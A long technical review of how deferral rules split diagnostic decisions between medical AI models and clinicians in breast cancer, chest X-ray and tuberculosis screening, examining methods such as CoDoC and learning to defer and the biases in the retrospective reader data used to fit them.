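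The check is therefore strong evidence that no practical rule using only those scores could have gained much by combining the two best models with these radiologists. More tuning cases or different smoothing would not have changed that. The radiologists may still have corrected some of the models' errors, but at any given score they may have introduced about as many new ones, and the score couldn't be used to predict which would happen.

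A person's age and history of tuberculosis treatment might also separate those cases. All five products were less accurate for people over 60 and for people who had been treated for tuberculosis before. Qin and colleagues suspect that the models classify old scars as active disease. A rule that used age and treatment history could send these X-rays to a radiologist, but that would help only if the radiologist read them more accurately than the product did.

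Qin and colleagues' counts give some reason for doubt. Among the 3,586 people with earlier treatment, the radiologists graded 2,436 X-rays as possible or likely tuberculosis, but only 608 of the 3,586 had a positive Xpert test. Even if those they flagged included all 608, they also flagged 1,828 of the 2,978 people who tested negative, so their false-alarm rate was at least 61%, compared with 37.5% overall. The radiologists apparently struggled with the same X-rays as the models. But they didn't know who had been treated before, and a radiologist in a clinic might, so deferral may work better in practice than these figures suggest.

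The result also applies only to radiologists like these. A panel of specialists might have improved on the two best models. A more complete reference standard than Xpert might also have changed the comparison, because Xpert misses some tuberculosis that a sputum culture would detect. A radiologist who correctly suspected one of those cases would count as wrong.

A hospital can run the same check before deciding whether to adopt deferral, since it needs only the past scores, decisions and outcomes that CoDoC already uses. If the result were like that for manufacturers 4 and 5, the hospital would not need to fit a rule, and Dvijotham and colleagues think such a result could also help in planning quality assurance. A more promising result would still need confirmation on separate cases, because some of the apparent room for improvement will be due to chance.

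### Unfamiliar readers and subgroups

Radiologists join and leave, so CoDoC will often defer to someone whose past decisions were not used to fit it. To test this, Dvijotham and colleagues took each reader in the English test set who was absent from the tuning data and analysed that reader's cases separately. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every one of these readers, with average gains of 5.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity.

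These gains are measured against each reader working alone. The model alone was already better than the average first reader, so the programme would have gained some of the improvement by using only the model. The test shows that the rule didn't depend on a few familiar readers, but it doesn't show whether deferring to each new reader was better than never deferring.

The researchers also divided the English women by age and breast density, and tested the version of CoDoC that deferred to the first reader and favoured sensitivity. In every subgroup, it did better than the reader and better than the model on at least one of sensitivity and specificity. That is a modest standard, because sensitivity can rise while specificity falls, as happened in the test set as a whole. Among women over 70, for example, CoDoC's specificity was below the first reader's, so a programme mainly concerned about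 false alarms in this group would have done better to leave all of these women's cases to the reader.

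## Can the rule do better if it sees more than the model's score?

CoDoC uses only the model's score, so it treats two women with the same score alike. A rule that also used the mammogram or the woman's age could send just one of them to a radiologist. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains such rules. Before any clinician sees a case, a second model, the rejector, predicts whether the diagnostic model or a clinician will get it right. The rejector can use the image, the patient's records, the diagnostic model's output or just the name of the finding.

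### The loss and its stand-in

For a past case, let *e*ₘ be 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let *e*ₕ be the same for the clinician. Let *r* be 1 if the rejector hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. The loss for that case is

(1 − *r*) × *e*ₘ + *r* × *e*ₕ

The average of this loss over all cases is the error rate of the model and clinician combined. According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the best rejector compares *h* with *m* as before, using all the information available to it and adding no penalty for a reading.

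Training on this loss directly is difficult. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each meant to lower the loss a little. But a small adjustment usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, until some case switches from one decider to the other and the number jumps. Mozannar and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even when the model and the rejector are each limited to a straight boundary through the data and some pair of boundaries makes no errors. No fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

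Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smoother loss whose minimum should lead to the same decisions. The surrogate in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* treats "defer" as an additional diagnosis. For a mammogram, the network outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: healthy, cancer and defer. If the true diagnosis is *y*, the loss is

−log *p*(*y*) − (1 − *e*ₕ) × log *p*(defer)

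If the clinician was wrong, the second term disappears, and the network can lower its loss only by giving the true diagnosis a higher probability. If the clinician was right, giving "defer" a higher probability also lowers the loss, so the network has to divide probability between "defer" and the true diagnosis.

Suppose 30% of the women with a certain kind of mammogram have cancer, and radiologists judge 80% of these mammograms correctly. The outputs that minimise the surrogate are 0.39 for healthy, 0.17 for cancer and 0.44 for defer, so the case goes to a radiologist. If radiologists judged only 60% correctly, the outputs would be 0.44 for healthy and 0.38 for defer, so the model would classify the case as healthy instead of deferring. Both decisions also minimise the original loss.

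That guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any rule. Mozannar and colleagues found that this surrogate reached only 89.1% accuracy on artificial data where a pair of straight boundaries could achieve perfect accuracy. Their proposed alternative, which doesn't penalise the network for failing to learn a diagnosis the clinician already gets right, reached 97.9%.

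The choice of loss mattered less on real readings. The same researchers tested seven methods on about 4,000 chest X-rays, using a randomly chosen radiologist's label as the human decision and a consensus as the truth. For pneumothorax, or air around the lung, uncertainty-based deferral was right 97.2% of the time. A method that predicts the model's and the radiologist's errors separately and compares them, as Raghu and colleagues had done for eye photographs, was right 97.8% of the time, and no method did better. For cloudy patches in the lung, the same two methods scored 89.9% and 90.5%, and the new surrogate scored 91.3%. With about 800 X-rays in each test set, 0.6 points is about five X-rays. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the method that compares predicted errors first.

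### Training together or in two stages

Training the model together with the rejector lets the model adapt to the clinicians' strengths, and it can also use data more efficiently. In a test with everyday photographs and a simulated expert, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* reports 70.1% accuracy from 2,000 training images, compared with 62.3% when separate networks estimated the model's and the expert's chances of being right.

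But a model trained this way may do poorly on the cases it usually hands over, so a hospital couldn't safely rely on it for those cases on a night when all its radiologists are busy. Mozannar and colleagues add a term to their loss that makes the model learn every case to some extent, though it then specialises less.

In the two-stage form, the diagnostic model stays fixed and only the rejector learns. For each past case, the rejector assigns a probability *p* to every available decider, and its loss is the sum of −log *p* over the deciders that were right. It therefore learns to favour whoever tends to be right on similar cases. CoDoC also leaves the model fixed, but it estimates its curves as functions of a single score. A rejector that takes images as input may have thousands of numbers for each case, so it can find finer patterns but needs many more cases to tell real patterns from chance.

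### Adding a third option

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) let a two-stage rejector assign each decision to the model, a radiologist working alone, or a radiologist who sees the model's output. They used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without a model's help. Each decision was about whether one X-ray showed one of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart.

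Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled their answers into one "meta-expert" with the model's help and another without it. On two larger sets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, they had real unaided readings but had to simulate the model and the radiologists who saw its output.

| Data | Model | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the model's output | Best rule with two options | Best rule with three options |
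|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| CheXpert | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Sun and colleagues.*

On Collab-CXR, ordinary learning to defer did no better than the model. With the third option, accuracy was 5.5 points higher than the model's, and the rejector deferred 38.2% of decisions.

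A third option might help when the model and the expert have different information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with four equally likely answers that depend on two yes-or-no facts. The model is given only one fact and the expert only the other, so each can narrow the answer to two possibilities and is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can raise accuracy above 50%, but anyone who knows both facts is always right. A radiologist who sees the model's output might similarly combine its information with their own, though the output can also mislead them. In Collab-CXR, seeing the output raised the radiologists' average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

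### Is 97.5% plausible?

The best rejector, a small neural network, reached 97.5% accuracy with only the name of the finding as input. Adding the model's output made no difference, and adding general image features as well lowered accuracy to 93.1%. Networks trained with a formal surrogate loss reached 94.4% at best, which was worse than those that predicted whether each decider would be right.

A rejector given only the finding must make the same choice for that finding on every X-ray. It might always leave enlarged hearts to the model, for example, and always send fractures to a radiologist who sees the model's output. It can therefore reach 97.5% accuracy only if the error rates of the best decider for each finding average 2.5% or less. Across all findings, the error rates were 8.0% for the model, 8.1% for radiologists alone and 7.7% for radiologists with the model's output. For that to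 happen, the other two deciders for each finding would have to be wrong nearly 11% of the time on average, more than four times as often as the best one.

Differences this large are possible, but if they existed, ordinary learning to defer should have done better on the same data. The model and the unaided radiologists had almost the same average accuracy. If they differed by four points on a typical finding, assigning each finding to whichever was better would have given about 94%. The two-option rule reached only 92.0%, so either the model and the radiologists were almost equally accurate on every finding or the rule failed to learn which was better.

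If they were equal on every finding, the whole gain must have come from radiologists who saw the model's output. That output would have had to make them, for example, about 11 points more accurate on half of the findings and about 10 points less accurate on the other half. It seems more likely that the two-option rule failed to learn. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small data set, although it needed to learn only 14 choices. In that case, the comparison between 92.0% and 97.5% exaggerates the value of the third option. Collab-CXR is public, so other researchers can settle this by calculating the accuracy of the three deciders on each of the 14 findings.

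The researchers tried 40 combinations of rejector and inputs, and 24 reached at least 95.5%, so picking the best one explains little of the gain. The small number of X-rays is a bigger concern. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the data, accuracy varied by only about half a point, but every division used the same 324 X-rays, so the result could be quite different at another hospital.

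Pooling the radiologists' opinions is also unrealistic. A hospital would defer to one radiologist, without other readers' opinions to help cancel out that person's errors. And if the rejector sends five of the 14 findings to a radiologist every time, a radiologist has to open every X-ray, even though the deferral rate is only 38.2%.

The results on the larger sets don't confirm the main result. Sun and colleagues simulated the model and the assisted radiologists by randomly flipping some of the true answers, with a different error rate for each finding. This built in the pattern a rejector needs, in which different deciders are better at different findings. Random flips also don't reproduce the tendency of a real model and real radiologists to fail on the same difficult images.

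Sun and colleagues' new contribution appears to be their use of real readings made with the model's output in view. They describe their work as the first to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, but CoDoC had already learned when to defer from real readings of mammograms and chest X-rays. A narrow definition of learning to defer might exclude CoDoC because it has no rejector that reads the image, but Mozannar and colleagues had trained such rejectors on real radiologists' labels in 2023. Earlier work had also given the rule more than two choices. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, credit LECODU with both deferring cases and combining human and model judgements.

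### Do clinicians know anything the model does not?

Before training a rejector, a hospital can check whether its clinicians' decisions contain any information the model lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this and applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin.

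The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, or died or had to return to hospital within 30 days. By that standard, the score did at least as well as the doctors. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 24%. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have put 80% in hospital, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 33%.

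The test compares patients whom the score does not distinguish. Suppose two have identical values for all nine facts, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. The admitted patient later needs an urgent procedure, and the other recovers without trouble. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, a swap would be as likely to correct errors as to create them.

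Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It changed nothing in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. The researchers then generated 1,000 artificial data sets by making these swaps at random, and the doctors' real decisions were more accurate than those in essentially all of them. The doctors must have used information outside the nine facts. They may have considered whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but do not count towards the score.

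A doctor's decision can affect the outcome used to judge it, since admitted patients are more likely to have a procedure. In these hospitals, a different specialist usually decided on urgent procedures, and the researchers also counted patients who went home and had to come back. Both facts reduce the problem but may not remove it.

Even a clear result doesn't show that deferral would work. A rejector that uses only the nine facts can't defer one patient in a matched pair without deferring the other. It has to defer everyone with those values or no one, and deferring them helps only if the doctor does better than the model on the whole group. Alur and colleagues therefore treat their test as checking a necessary condition. CoDoC's upper-bound check is closer to the practical question because it measures what deferral by score could gain. If the doctors' advantage comes from asking about blood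 thinners, the hospital might do better to record the answer and give it to the model.

### Patients whom eight models cannot tell apart

No two X-rays are identical, so the same test can't be used directly on images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group images that look alike to a chosen set of models. Within such a group, each model's output must have almost no relationship with the truth. Formally, for every model *f* in the set,

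|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α

where *X* is the image, *Y* is the true answer and α is a small number. If a radiologist's answers still vary with the truth inside the group, the radiologist has noticed something that none of these models captures.

The researchers applied this to 500 chest X-rays and eight models from a public competition. Five radiologists set the reference diagnoses by majority vote, and three others served as the clinicians under test. For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, the three performed about as well as the models overall. But for 148 X-rays, nearly 30% of the total, all eight models gave a positive result. The published rates imply these counts for that group.

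| Who decides | Found, of 106 with atelectasis | Cleared, of 42 without | Right, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

*Counts worked out from the percentages that Alur and colleagues report.*

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on this group, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. That coefficient is zero when every answer is the same, and the models gave every patient in this group the same answer, so they could not have scored above zero. Measured by accuracy, two radiologists each got one more answer right than the models did, and the third got nine fewer. Deferring to Radiologist 1 would avoid 18 false alarms but miss 17 collapsed lungs, which is a bad trade if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

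The radiologists' answers still contain information. Without them, the best estimate for any patient in the group is a 72% chance of atelectasis. The chance rises to 79% if Radiologist 1 says yes and falls to 49% if the answer is no. Using these adjusted estimates lowers the average squared error from 0.203 to 0.187. The researchers prove that, within such groups, a simple formula based on the expert's answer can beat every model in the set whenever that answer is related closely enough to the truth. But a hospital that wants to avoid missed cases would still treat a patient with a 49% chance as positive, so Radiologist 1's answers wouldn't change any decisions there.

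The test also used the models' yes-or-no answers, not their scores. Some of the 148 X-rays may have scored just above a model's operating point and others far above it, so a higher operating point might have cleared some of the 42 people without atelectasis. But the radiologists saw only the X-ray. A doctor who can also examine the patient may know much more, so the researchers regard their result as a lower bound on what clinicians could add. They found a similar pattern for two of the four other conditions they studied, but had too few cases to be sure about the remaining two.

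### Rules for individual clinicians

Radiologist 2 would clear 20 of the 42 people without atelectasis but miss 29 cases, while Radiologist 3 would clear eight and miss seven. A rule fitted to their average would suit neither, but a hospital could not fit a separate rule for a newly hired radiologist because it would have no past decisions to use.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trains a single rejector for a whole population of experts. For each new expert, the rejector receives a few past cases with the expert's answers and the true ones. A network summarises these cases and predicts whether the expert will be right about the next image. The same predictions fill in the experts' missing answers during training, so each expert needs to label only a small part of the data. The paper reports results that soon approach those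 of a rejector trained on complete labels, in some tests starting from only two examples per class.

These experts were simulated in a way that makes their abilities easy to learn. They labelled photographs of objects, clothes or traffic signs, and each expert was always right about certain classes and always wrong about the rest. One example from a class is enough to show whether such an expert can recognise it. But a radiologist may find 65% of cancers, and a handful of cases isn't enough to distinguish that from 75%. With ten cancers, the observed sensitivity would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. In a programme like Denmark's, where 0.8% of screenings involve a cancer, a new radiologist would have to read about 1,250 mammograms to encounter ten.

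Giving newcomers a prepared test would avoid the wait. In *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026), a new user first labels a small set of cases with known answers. The software matches the user's mistakes to one of several profiles it has learned from earlier users, such as people who confuse the same two classes. It then uses a model trained for that profile. This needs less data because the software only chooses among a few profiles instead of estimating every user's error rates from scratch. A hospital could include as many cancers in the test as it liked, although radiologists may read a test set differently from an ordinary day's mammograms.

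L2CU uses both the user's label and the image to produce the final answer. It is not a deferral system, because the user's decision isn't final, and the software may overrule a label that was right. Pitawela and colleagues therefore measure the share of wrong labels it corrects and the share of right labels it makes wrong. They pair it only with users who did worse than the model on the initial test. They evaluated it on one set of medical images and on everyday photographs, clothing and news articles, and report that it beat both individual users and leading deferral methods.

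## What errors does retrospective reader data build into the rule?

Threshold search, CoDoC and trained rejectors all depend on retrospective reader data, which record how clinicians judged past cases. Errors in these data carry over into the rule, which will defer too many cases if the data overstate radiologists' accuracy and too few if they overstate the model's. Adding more cases of the same kind reduces only the errors due to chance.

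### Cancers that only the model found

A screening programme normally confirms a cancer by biopsy, and a woman has a biopsy only if somebody recalls her or she develops symptoms. If the radiologists miss her cancer, the records may list her as healthy. A model that correctly flagged her mammogram then appears to have raised a false alarm. Statisticians call this verification bias.

In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, and the radiologists find 70 of the cancers. The model finds 72, of which the radiologists found 60 and missed 12. It also raises 297 false alarms.

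| | Records include every cancer | Records include only cancers found after recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the records | 100 | 70 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 70.0% | 100% |
| Model's sensitivity | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Model's apparent false alarms | 297 | 309 |
| Cancers apparently lost if radiologists decide every case the model flags | 12 | 0 |

*Invented numbers.*

With incomplete records, the model seems 14 points less sensitive than the radiologists, when it is actually two points more sensitive. Its measured specificity falls just from 97.0% to 96.9%, so a programme that looked only at false alarms would miss the problem.

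The last row shows that radiologists would dismiss 12 real cancers if they decided all the cases the model flags. In the incomplete records they dismiss none, so deferring these cases appears to remove false alarms without missing any cancers. Unless the programme penalised readings, CoDoC would defer them all and lose the cancers that only the model can find. The bias also causes too much deferral at low scores, because it exaggerates what radiologists add there. They find ten cancers that the model misses, which is 10% of all the cancers but 14% of the recorded ones.

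Leibig and colleagues had no data on interval cancers and faced a milder version of this problem. They counted a cancer that one reader missed if the other reader found it, and they counted a woman as healthy only if she had a normal follow-up. If the model correctly flagged a cancer that both readers missed, the flag therefore counted as neither a correct detection nor a false alarm.

The New York data used for CoDoC are closer to the invented example. Dvijotham and colleagues counted a cancer in those data only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Follow-up in England lasted 39 months, long enough to include the next routine screen. The shorter follow-up probably helps explain why the radiologists' sensitivity was 96.7% in New York, compared with 62.7% for the first reader in England. The populations also differ, so follow-up may not account for the whole gap.

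Changing the reference standard within one dataset gives clearer evidence. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's model on mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. Over 39 months, 2,001 of the women were diagnosed with cancer: 876 after that screen, 336 between screens and 789 at the next routine screen. Measured against all these diagnoses, the model had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. The model therefore flagged about 208 more cancers than the first reader and raised roughly 1,000 more false alarms.

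When the researchers counted only screen-detected cancers, the same model at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 91.3%. Double reading would have a sensitivity close to 100% on this measure because it found those cancers in the first place. With 39 months of follow-up, the model was more sensitive than double reading.

The Danish data show a similar effect with a single reader. Kühl and colleagues found that the first reader caught 84.9% of the screen-detected cancers and the model 79.1%, so a hospital that knew only about those cancers would conclude the reader was almost six points more sensitive. When interval cancers are also counted, the reader and the model are equally sensitive. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of seven retrospective studies, also found that error rates at the same threshold varied with how complete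 the reference standard was.

Longer follow-up is the main remedy, but it introduces another error because some later cancers weren't yet visible on the original mammogram. Google's model flagged 25.1% of the mammograms of women whose cancer was found at the next screen. Only 53.1% of those flags marked the place where the cancer later appeared. A flag elsewhere might have led to further tests that found nothing, yet it counts as a correct detection. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* notes that few studies check for this.

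Readers can also mark the wrong place. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial model with 1,258 British readers on 600 test cases. When a correct answer required a mark on the cancer, the average reader's sensitivity fell from 87.5% to 83.2%, and the model's from 88.7% to 87.5%. Ignoring location therefore overstated the readers' sensitivity more than the model's, though the reverse could happen with another model or set of cases.

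Hospitals also have to find the cancers diagnosed after a screen. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases were missing some of these interval cancers, so they added randomly chosen known ones until each service matched its nationally reported rate. They excluded women without a follow-up screen unless the women were too old to be invited again or already had a cancer diagnosis, and they acknowledge that this may have removed underserved women who couldn't attend regularly. A rule fitted to such data may suit regular attenders better than women who attend only once.

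The tuberculosis data from Dhaka have little verification bias, because everyone had a sputum test whatever their X-ray showed. A screening programme can't do a biopsy on every woman, so it has to wait for missed cancers to appear.

### Decisions made after seeing another opinion

British readers often work in sequence, and the second can see the first reader's decision, as was the practice at four of the five services in Kelly and colleagues' study. The second reader's recorded decisions therefore partly reflect the first reader's judgment.

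Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 65% of cancers. As second reader, she sees the first reader's flags, which mark 40% of the cancers she would otherwise miss. If she accepts 60% of the flags on those cancers, her recorded sensitivity is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.60, or about 73%. A rule fitted to her records would overestimate her sensitivity as 73% when it sent her cases with no earlier opinion attached, and would therefore defer too many cases to her. Her recorded readings would also agree too closely with the first reader's, so the hospital would underestimate what an independent second opinion could add.

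This problem doesn't affect CoDoC's results for the first reader, who had no earlier opinion to see. It also doesn't affect the results for double reading, provided that deferred cases still go through the same sequence of readers. The error arises when a hospital uses a decision made in one workflow to predict the decision in another.

Arbitrators are an extreme case. Danish arbitrators had a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 52.5%, but all 7,438 examinations they judged were disputed, and they knew both earlier verdicts. We can infer little from those figures about how the same radiologists would do if a model sent them its uncertain cases directly.

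Retrospective data doesn't include decisions that clinicians never had to make. Kelly and colleagues simulated the model as a replacement for the second reader and estimated that it would save 32% of reading time, raise cancer detection by 17.7% and increase arbitration readings by 60%. As in the Australian simulation, no arbitrator had judged the new disagreements. The researchers counted cancers sent to arbitration as detected, but arbitrators might have dismissed some of them, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

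### Decisions made for a study

Few women in ordinary screening have cancer, so researchers often ask radiologists to read a set of mammograms with a much higher proportion of cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women with cancer. Double reading of these mammograms in ordinary screening had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. When three other radiologists read them for the study, without AI, sensitivity was 81% and specificity was 67%.

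The researchers did not tell these radiologists how many cancers to expect, but they suspect that the readers gradually noticed there were many and became more willing to recall women. It may also have mattered that the readers had no earlier mammograms or biopsy history to consult, and that their decisions would not bring healthy women back for tests. The British test cases that Taib and colleagues used were chosen to be difficult and included a high proportion of cancers, and the average reader's specificity on them was only 79.2%.

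Such figures can reverse a deferral decision. For example, a band of scores below the operating point might contain 2% of all cancers and 10% of all healthy women. If radiologists did as well in that band as they did overall in the Swedish data, deferring the band to them would raise sensitivity by 1.2 points and lower specificity by 0.2 points, based on the routine readings. Based on the study readings, it would raise sensitivity by 1.6 points but lower specificity by 3.3 points. With sensitivity and specificity weighted equally, CoDoC would defer the band if it used the routine readings and leave it to the model if it used the study readings.

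Above the operating point, the error can be in the opposite direction. Radiologists who are readier to recall patients miss fewer of the cancers the model would catch, so deferring to them on the model's positive calls looks safer than it would be in routine screening. A hospital should therefore fit its rule to decisions from ordinary work, even if it takes longer to collect enough cancer cases.

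### Few cancers, and fewer disagreements

Even perfectly recorded data leave room for chance. If a reader's true sensitivity is *s*, the standard error of an estimate from *n* cancers is

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

For a sensitivity of 85%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with the 26 cancers in CoDoC's New York tuning set, and 2.3 points with the 243 in the British one. The 95% margins of error are about twice as large, at 14 and 4.5 points.

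A deferral rule needs more than this, because only the cancers on which the reader and the model disagree help to choose between them. If the two are about equally sensitive and disagree on a share *d* of *n* cancers, the standard error of the difference in their sensitivity is roughly √(*d*/*n*). At the Danish disagreement rate of 23%, they would disagree on about 56 of 243 cancers, giving a standard error of 3.1 points, or about six of 26 cancers, giving a standard error of 9.4 points.

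The rule also has to divide these cases by score. If the 56 disagreements were spread evenly across five bands, each would contain about 11. Suppose the reader was right on seven of the 11 in one band and the model on the other four. If they were equally likely to be right in that band, the reader would do at least that well 27% of the time by chance. With six disagreements in total, most bands would contain one or none.

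Even very large studies include few cancers in some subgroups. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity in Kelly and colleagues' data, the model's sensitivity was 4.8 points below the first reader's, and it failed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. The group had only 21 cancers, so the difference corresponds to a single woman. A rule that gave this group its own deferral region on this evidence would be overfitted to one case.

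### What the disagreements look like

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examines more closely the cancers that matter most to a rule. Its researchers searched 1,829 mammograms, 421 of them with cancer, that 39 radiologists had read for earlier studies. They selected 15 cancers that the AI had missed and 11 that readers had missed, and asked 14 other radiologists to review them all.

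The cancers that the AI missed were smaller and harder to see than those that readers missed. The reviewers reported no visible lesion in 29.0% of their readings of the AI's misses, compared with 15.6% for the readers' misses. They judged the readers' misses very likely to be malignant more often (32.5% against 19.5%), although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that readers had mostly overlooked the cancers they missed, while the AI had scored its misses too low, sometimes only just below the threshold.

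If that is right, widening the deferral band slightly below the operating point might recover some of the AI's misses. But the reviewers often disagreed about these images. Their agreement on how likely cancer was scored 0.16 for the AI's misses and 0.05 for the readers' misses, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another radiologist might judge the same deferred case differently, so one recorded decision is weak evidence of what deferral would achieve.

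Ten of the 11 cancers in the sample that readers had missed came from one centre, in Padua, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A cancer counted as missed if at least one reader had judged it normal or benign, so other readers may have found it. The original readings have all the drawbacks of reading for a study, and they came from collections in which 15% to 42% of mammograms showed cancer.

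The threshold also determines which cancers count as the AI's misses. This study set it at 10 out of 100, on the manufacturer's advice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used 40 for software from the same company, and Kühl and colleagues used about 80. A cancer that scored 30 would be a detection in this study and a miss in the other two. A hospital therefore has to compile its own list of disagreements at the threshold it will use.

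### When the scores move

A rule can fit its tuning data well and still fail because the machines, the readers or the model have since changed. After their retrospective test, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's model at 12 sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. It scored the mammograms of 9,266 women within minutes, but its results did not affect their care. The researchers had used the older data to set a threshold for each of the two screening services.

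At first, the model would have recalled far too many women. Its recall rate was 11.3% at one service, compared with 3.8% for the first reader, and 12.3% at the other, compared with 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming for a rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. In the remaining weeks, the model's rate was 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, while first readers recalled 4.7% at both. The second service still missed the target by more than three points.

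The model still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new data when the researchers used comparable definitions of cancer. But its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Kelly and colleagues report an eight-year gap between the tuning data and the deployment, and name newer X-ray machines as one likely cause of the shift. In the retrospective data, the model had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer.

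The same shift would displace every boundary in a deferral rule, although Kelly and colleagues weren't testing deferral. Under decision referral, many healthy women would move from the band that radiologists read into the band that the model recalls by itself. Others would move out of the band that the model clears, so radiologists would have more to read.

Repairing a deferral rule is also harder than resetting a threshold. The researchers could see within two weeks that the recall rate was too high, without knowing who had cancer. To refit a deferral rule, they would have needed to know whether the model or the reader was right. The whole deployment found 73 cancers, and at the Danish rate the model and the reader would have disagreed on about 17 of them. The researchers had also followed the women for only three months, so nearly all interval cancers were still unknown, and verification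 bias would have favoured the readers again.

The two remedies therefore conflict. Data with 39 months of follow-up are always more than three years old, while data from the current machines lack most of the missed cancers. One compromise is to keep the old estimates of who is right and convert the score boundaries to the new machine's scale. If a boundary used to separate the highest-scoring 5% of women from the rest, the hospital would move it to wherever it separates the top 5% now. This assumes that the new machine shifts the scores without changing their order, and that the mix of women hasn't changed. The unchanged AUC in London is consistent with the first assumption but doesn't prove it.

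Readers' performance can also change after the tuning data are collected. Kelly and colleagues noticed that radiologists had become more specific, especially at the second service. A rule fitted to the old decisions would underestimate how many false alarms today's readers could prevent, and would defer to them on too few of the women the model would recall. CoDoC's gains with readers who were not in its tuning data suggest that ordinary staff turnover is less of a problem, but those readers worked in the same screening programme as those who were.

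Deferral can change how radiologists behave by changing the mixture of cases they read. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that readers who receive a list rich in cancers will become more sensitive and less specific. The proportion of cancers in the list depends on the rule. In the Dutch study, the uncertain 62% of examinations contained about 59% of the cancers, so radiologists would have seen cancer about as often as before. In the invented CoDoC example, the deferred band just below the operating point had a cancer rate of about 3%, five times the usual rate. Both cancer rates are far below the 50% in the Swedish experiment, so any shift in behavior should be much smaller, but nobody can estimate it from decisions made before deferral began.

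### What adequate tuning data would contain

For a breast screening programme that wants to fit a rule around a finished model, these requirements follow:

- The examinations should be consecutive ones from the programme itself, scored by the exact version of the model it will use. First visits should appear in their usual proportion. In Kelly and colleagues' data, first readers recalled 11.8% of women on a first visit, about twice their overall rate.
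- The human decisions should come from routine work and match the planned workflow. If one radiologist will decide deferred cases, the programme should use decisions that radiologists made without seeing another opinion. If double reading will decide them, it should use the final verdict.
- A cancer registry should supply all diagnoses up to and including the next routine screen. The programme should record how each cancer came to light, then refit the rule without the next-round cancers to see whether its decisions change.
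- The set should contain about 350 cancers if the model and the readers disagree as often as in Denmark. This gives a 95% margin of five points on the difference in their sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues suggest 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for each subgroup, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which would be enough if disagreements were about half as common.
- Any make of machine or group of women with its own deferral region needs that many cancers again. The programme should also set aside other women for choosing the amount of smoothing and for the final test.
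- A few thousand recent examinations, with or without outcomes, should show whether the scores still have the same distribution on the current machines.
- Once the rule is in use, radiologists should go on reading a random sample of the cases that the model keeps. Otherwise the programme will collect no new human decisions on those cases and won't be able to tell whether it should start deferring them.

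At the Danish cancer rate, a hospital would need about 43,000 examinations to include 350 cancers. Southern Denmark carries out that many in about eight months. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would need more than four years, and might well replace its machines or its model in that time. It would do better to pool its data with hospitals that use the same equipment, or to choose a rule with only one or two boundaries to estimate.

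## Do the gains hold once clinicians work with the system?

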